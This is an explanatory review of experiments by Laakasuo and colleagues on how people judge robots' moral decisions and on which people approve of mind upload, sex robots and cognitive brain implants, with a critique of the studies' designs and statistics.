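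In the drone experiments, people accepted the unthinking drone's decision to save the drunken pair about as readily as the human's, but they approved less of the thinking drone. This suggests that Bigman and Gray's explanation, that robots seem to lack a full mind, does not extend to ratings of particular decisions. If it did, a robot with more of a mind should get more approval.

Before the 2021 experiments, people looked at pictures of the robots and rated how far each seemed able to act and influence events. Asimo scored 4.32 and iClooney 4.33, yet participants later judged their decisions differently. In 2023, people rated the creepy mechanical robot as having about as much of a mind as the two less creepy robots.

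Laakasuo also tested mind perception statistically and found that the valley remained after adjusting for differences in how much mind participants attributed to each agent. He used a more complicated contrast, with unequal weights for the five agents, so the figures are useful only for comparison with one another. After the adjustment, the valley for utilitarian decisions went from 1.08 to 0.99, and the reverse pattern for deontological decisions went from 1.17 to 1.27.

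Adjusting for creepiness had a larger effect. The utilitarian valley shrank by about a third, to 0.74, and was no longer statistically significant, while the deontological pattern grew to 1.40. Creepiness may therefore explain part of the valley for utilitarian decisions, but the drop is too small to explain all of it. Creepiness cannot explain why people approved more of creepy robots that refused to sacrifice anyone.

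Laakasuo suggests that expectations explain the rest. Participants had rated the lifelike android as the least moral agent before reading any story, and its refusals to kill far exceeded that low expectation. But this is partly a result of how he measured surprise. He used the difference between the first rating and the later one, so the agent with the lowest first rating had the most room to surprise people.

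These results are evidence against mind perception as an explanation of the differences between robots, but they don't show whether it explains the general aversion that Bigman and Gray studied. Laakasuo also adjusted for mind perception using a single average of pain, feeling, agency and consciousness. If people want a decision-maker to have feelings but distrust a machine that plans, the two effects could cancel out in that average.

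Mind could also matter by making a robot seem more blameworthy. People blame robots, although philosophers generally consider this absurd. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, trace the blame to people's willingness to credit machines with the guilty states of mind that lawyers call *mens rea*. They tested the idea with stories about an AI system that risks harming people. In one, from Kneer and Stuart's (2021) *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, the system might poison people with a new fertilizer. On this view, people blame a machine more if they think it understands the danger, because it then has less of an excuse.

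That fits the thinking drone better than Bigman and Gray's account does. It fits the android, which lost approval even when it only followed its programming, only if its humanlike body led people to assume it had a mind, contrary to its description in the story. Laakasuo's experiments don't rule out that explanation, because they measured how moral people found a decision, and someone can call a decision wrong without settling whether the robot knew better. Stuart and Kneer also warn that blaming machines could let the people who own, design or use them escape responsibility.

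### Why other laboratories get different results

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and two co-authors reported an effect of appearance that looks quite different from the moral uncanny valley. They used a trolley problem set in a coal mine, with the lives of four miners against the life of one. Drawings showed the decision-maker as a repairman, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI.

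In the first experiment, with 633 participants, people blamed the repairman more for diverting the train (47.9 on a 100-point scale) than for doing nothing (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31.4) than for diverting the train (24.0). They blamed the humanoid robot, like the repairman, more for diverting the train. This happened only when the wording was neutral, not when the story stressed that the train would head toward the single miner.

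The evidence that looks made the difference is weak. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the pattern, and people blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting. The third, with 423 participants, showed the pattern again, but the difference between the mechanical robot and the human was not significant (p = 0.08).

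Differences in the robots' pictures may explain part of the conflict with Laakasuo's work. Malle and Scheutz's participants rated the two drawn robots as equally trustworthy, intelligent and likeable, so the humanoid was probably not creepy. People could treat a pleasant humanoid like a human and still judge an unsettling one more harshly. But this cannot explain why Laakasuo's creepy mechanical robot received extra approval for refusing to sacrifice anyone, while the mechanical robot in the mine received more blame for standing by.

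Laakasuo thinks the type of dilemma matters most. Diverting a train puts a mechanism between the decision-maker and the victim. His stories include the footbridge dilemma, in which someone must push a person off a bridge to stop a trolley, and other similarly direct killings. He cites *Artificial intelligence and moral dilemmas* (2022), in which Zhang, Chen and Xu found in four studies with 804 participants that people think an AI is more likely than a human to make the utilitarian choice. According to Laakasuo, this expectation was stronger in direct dilemmas. But Zhang and colleagues measured what people expect an AI to do, and people can expect it to make the utilitarian choice without approving of that choice.

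Whether researchers ask about blame or wrongness may matter more than Laakasuo allows. He argues that ratings of blame and of morality usually agree, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain the conflict between his results and Malle and Scheutz's. But the two measures gave different results in Malle and Scheutz's own data. The participants who rated blame also said whether the decision was morally wrong, and on that question Malle and Scheutz found no significant asymmetry between the human and the mechanical robot in any of their three experiments. A yes-or-no answer is less sensitive than a 100-point scale, so it may have missed a small effect. Even so, Laakasuo's own question is closer to wrongness than to blame, and Malle and Scheutz had no clear finding on wrongness for his results to contradict.

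## Who approves of mind upload and sex robots

In the group's studies of mind upload and sex robots, a human makes the decision and uses the technology. The researchers mainly want to know which people approve, so they measure participants' traits and beliefs with questionnaires and compare the answers with ratings of a story. They also vary some story details at random, but they cannot randomly assign participants' religion or disgust sensitivity, so most of the findings are correlations.

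### A scientist copies his brain

In the mind upload story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time, while a computer copies how each cell works. When the copy is complete, the machines shut down, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The idea comes from a 1988 book by Hans Moravec. Participants rate statements about the scientist, for example that he acted in a morally correct way or that he should be punished.

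Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave versions of this story to 952 people in four samples for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018). For 160 library visitors in Espoo, they randomly varied whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and the destination made no significant difference. For another 221 visitors, it made no difference whether the scientist's heart kept beating after his brain stopped, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards.

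Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself. But the first experiment had only about 40 people per version, so it could easily have missed a difference of half a point. In the later studies, they replaced the injection with a capsule in case the needle disgusted people. They did not randomize that change, so they can compare the needle and the capsule only across different samples.

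### Why sexual disgust?

The group had found a link between sexual disgust and moral judgment in data it collected before the robot project began. *Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and Drosinou, 2017) studied 1,391 people in Finland and the Netherlands (the abstract gives 1,300). Participants rated how disgusting they found 21 things, including stepping on dog poop (germs), hearing two strangers have sex (sex) and shoplifting a candy bar (moral offences). They also judged 12 dilemmas, including the footbridge dilemma.

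The researchers expected people with high moral disgust to reject such killings, but found no association. Sexual disgust was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on that measure associated with roughly a third of a point less acceptance of the utilitarian choice. People more easily disgusted by germs accepted that choice slightly more, but this result depended on the statistical model.

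Laakasuo and colleagues suggest, in hindsight, that sexual disgust evolved to help people reject unsuitable mates, and that someone who would coolly kill one person to save several makes an unappealing partner and parent. People who are choosy about mates might therefore avoid making that choice themselves. They also suggest that people who accept the killings may be both more psychopathic and less choosy about mates. The study does not show which explanation is right, but it led the group to expect that sexual disgust would predict condemnation of mind upload too.

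It did in both samples where the researchers reported testing it. The table shows how much approval changed for each extra point on a trait, holding the other traits in that analysis constant. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Concern for purity | Interest in science fiction | Sexual disgust | Variation in approval explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | −0.25 | +0.10 | Not reported | 20% |
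| 160 library visitors | −0.27 | +0.24 | Not reported | 31% |
| 221 library visitors | −0.27 | +0.29 | −0.20 | 32% |
| 303 Finnish students | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.17 | 9% |

Two people three points apart on sexual disgust would differ by about half a point in approval. Disgust at germs, disgust at moral offences, personality, and skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes did not predict approval. Americans who were more religious condemned upload more, but among the Finns religiosity stopped predicting condemnation once the analysis included purity and other moral concerns.

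Purity and sexual disgust overlap more than they appear to in the table. The purity questionnaire includes a question about whether chastity is an important virtue, so both scales partly measure attitudes to sex. Most participants did not find the story very disgusting. Average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions felt were below 3 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers offer two explanations for why people who are easily disgusted by sex object to a man copying his brain, but they tested neither. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo pointed out that nobody can have children biologically with a digitised person. Digital minds could multiply by division, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. The paper suggests that people may object to treating the human mind as a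 thing. The researchers also take the link between sexual disgust and disapproval as a hint of a biological component, but a questionnaire cannot show whether a person's disgust comes from biology or upbringing.

Science fiction raises a similar problem, because films and books may make mind upload familiar and therefore acceptable, or people who already like such ideas may seek out science fiction. The science fiction scale includes statements such as "I think science fiction is an interesting topic", so it measures enthusiasm as well as exposure. Interest in science fiction may still explain why Finnish men approved of upload more than Finnish women did, since the gap was no longer significant once the analysis took that interest into account.

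### Is upload a way to die or a way to live?

The 2018 paper also reports that people who fear death and people who condemn suicide approve more of mind upload. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that participants saw the procedure as extending life, even though the scientist's body collapses. Both associations are weak and come from the sample of 221 library visitors. The association with fear of death was no longer significant once the analysis included sexual disgust and purity.

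The researchers may even have interpreted the suicide result backwards. All four statements on the scale favour accepting suicide, for example that people should have the right to take their own lives, and the methods section describes a high score as approval of suicide. A positive association with approval of upload would mean that people who accept suicide also tend to accept upload, which would fit the view that participants saw the procedure as a kind of suicide. Unless the researchers reversed the scores without reporting it, their conclusion contradicts their data.

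### Manipulative people and the first upload

In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo said he has spent much of his adult life around transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Some AI safety researchers worry that a callous person could be among the first to upload their mind, gain superhuman abilities in digital form, and dominate everyone else.

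In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) examined whether people with antisocial traits find upload more acceptable. They surveyed 1,007 English speakers on Prolific, with no experimental manipulation. Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a manipulative and self-interested outlook, and at 0.15 with psychopathy. It correlated more strongly with acceptance of utilitarian killings in the 12 dilemmas (0.26) and with sexual disgust, where people more prone to disgust approved less (−0.32). Approval shared about 3 percent of its variation with Machiavellianism and 10 percent with sexual disgust, based on the squared correlations. In a further analysis, political conservatism did not account for the link with sexual disgust.

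The team had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy rather than Machiavellianism. The psychopathy link was weak and disappeared when the researchers simplified their model, so they substituted Machiavellianism and got a better fit. When they entered both traits together with narcissism, only Machiavellianism predicted approval. Laakasuo and colleagues explain the difference by saying that psychopathy involves impulsiveness, while a technology that might bring power in the distant future would appeal to a schemer. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and the two traits' simple correlations with approval are almost the same size.

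They overstate their findings when they write that these "substantiate" the safety researchers' worry. Participants judged someone else's decision, and approving of it is different from wanting to be uploaded, let alone wanting to use upload to control people. A small average tendency among ordinary survey-takers is also weak evidence about the rare, dangerous individual who might achieve upload first.

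The story gives manipulative people another reason to approve. In the version printed with the paper, the scientist, Henry Willington, skips the permits for human experiments because getting them would take too long. People who think rules don't apply to them may mind this less. The group could test this by giving half the participants a story in which Henry has the permits.

### Souls and the afterlife

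The 2018 paper starts from the idea that people intuitively separate mind from body. Many cultures have had rules about where souls may go, often tied to purity and backed by disgust. Moving a mind into a computer might break such a rule. But its studies did not measure what participants believed about souls, so they could not test this explanation directly.

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) returned to the 2021 survey and divided its 1,007 respondents by what they believed happens to consciousness at death. Approval of mind upload averaged 4.58 among the 298 who thought consciousness ends, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives. The gap between believers and non-believers is about two thirds of a point, and even the believers averaged close to the middle of the scale.

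People who felt that their lives matter in the grand scheme of the universe also approved less (a correlation of −0.19). Feeling that life makes sense or has a purpose was more weakly associated with approval, and these associations disappeared when the analysis included mattering. Laakasuo and colleagues report that mattering was most strongly associated with disapproval among people unsure about an afterlife, but the estimates for the three groups overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

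Non-believers have an obvious reason to welcome upload, since it offers the only life after death they can expect. Believers' disapproval is harder to explain, because not needing something is no reason to condemn it. The researchers point out that most people don't need glasses but don't condemn those who wear them. The paper suggests that believers may see upload as suicide, or as cheating God of the right to decide when a life ends. People who feel that they matter may already expect to leave a legacy, or may regard the body as sacred.

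The researchers call these findings exploratory and say they cannot fully explain the associations. Participants also answered the afterlife question after reading a story about a mind that leaves its body and wakes up elsewhere, so the story could have affected their answers.

### Paying for sex with a robot

The sex robot study has a stronger design, because its main comparison is randomized. *Moral psychology of sex robots* (Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues, 2020) uses a story set in 2035 about a 30-year-old man who visits a brothel on a business trip. A sign reads either "All our workers are real women" or "You cannot tell our robots from real women", and the man is either married or single.

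In a pilot with 172 library visitors in Helsinki, people condemned the man's actions less when he paid for a robot. The published gap is 0.78 points on a seven-point scale, but this appears to be the gap for the married man. The gap for the single man, calculated from the same figures, is only about 0.2. The difference between these gaps was not significant in a sample this small. The main experiment, with 260 people at a university library, also varied whether the client was a man or a woman. Participants again condemned paying for a robot less harshly, especially when the client was married.

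Koverola and colleagues think many people do not count sex with a robot as infidelity, or count it as a milder kind, which would explain why it matters whether the client is married. A human sex worker can also suffer or be exploited, which could make paying for a human seem worse whether or not the client is married. In the pilot, people who cared more about harm condemned the client more.

The main experiment also measured disgust sensitivity. Sensitivity to germs was associated with how people judged sex with a human worker, but not sex with a robot, probably because people think of other people's bodies as sources of infection and of robots as machines. This fits the researchers' conclusion that people see a sex robot as a robot, even if it looks human. The explanation is incomplete, however, because a robot that many clients use could also carry germs. The researchers randomized the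 type of worker but not participants' disgust sensitivity, so another trait correlated with it could be responsible for the association.

In the pilot, people more open to casual sex condemned the client less, and those more concerned with purity condemned him more. Women condemned him more than men did, but this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for openness to casual sex and interest in science fiction.

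### Brain implants

In the 2018 paper, the group considered whether purity and sexual disgust might predict opposition to human enhancement in general. The group has since studied a more modest technology, brain implants that improve thinking. In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (2022), Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues ran six vignette experiments measuring approval, perceived fairness and whether people saw someone with an implant as less human. As the title indicates, people accept implants more readily as treatment than as a boost.

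This suggests testing a version of the mind upload story in which the scientist is dying. In the current version, Henry is 42 and no illness is mentioned. If people approved more of the dying scientist, their objection would be partly to Henry's reasons and not only to moving a mind out of its body.

### A moral view or a reaction to the story?

Koverola and colleagues accept that people might react differently in real life than to imaginary cases, but argue that the ratings reveal how people see themselves, and that this self-image affects public opinion and the "moral climate" of a society. This defence is reasonable for sex robots, since most people already have views on prostitution and infidelity. It works less well for mind upload, because nobody has uploaded a mind and few participants can have had a settled opinion about it before they read the story.

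The questionnaire makes the problem worse by mixing different reactions. In the 2021 and 2023 papers, its nine items cover how moral and how appealing Henry's decision was, whether it makes the reader angry, and whether the law should allow it. Answers to the nine items are closely correlated, which could reflect each person's moral view of the decision or just the good or bad feeling the story left.

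None of the items asks whether Henry survived, so the ratings may mix judgments of a daring experiment, from readers who think he woke up in the computer, with judgments of a suicide, from readers who think the computer holds only a copy. To avoid the puzzle of two Henrys existing at once, the researchers chose a procedure that destroys the brain. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly capture attitudes to suicide, but reply that the other associations remained when the 2018 study took those attitudes into account. They also suggest trying forms of upload that rule out death.

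Concern for purity and familiarity with science fiction predicted how much people approved of mind upload in both the United States and Finland, and still did after the researchers changed details of the story. This is better evidence that the responses reflect a real moral view. But participants in every sample read about a lone scientist who experiments on himself and succeeds. They might judge upload differently if a hospital offered it to patients, or if it sometimes failed.
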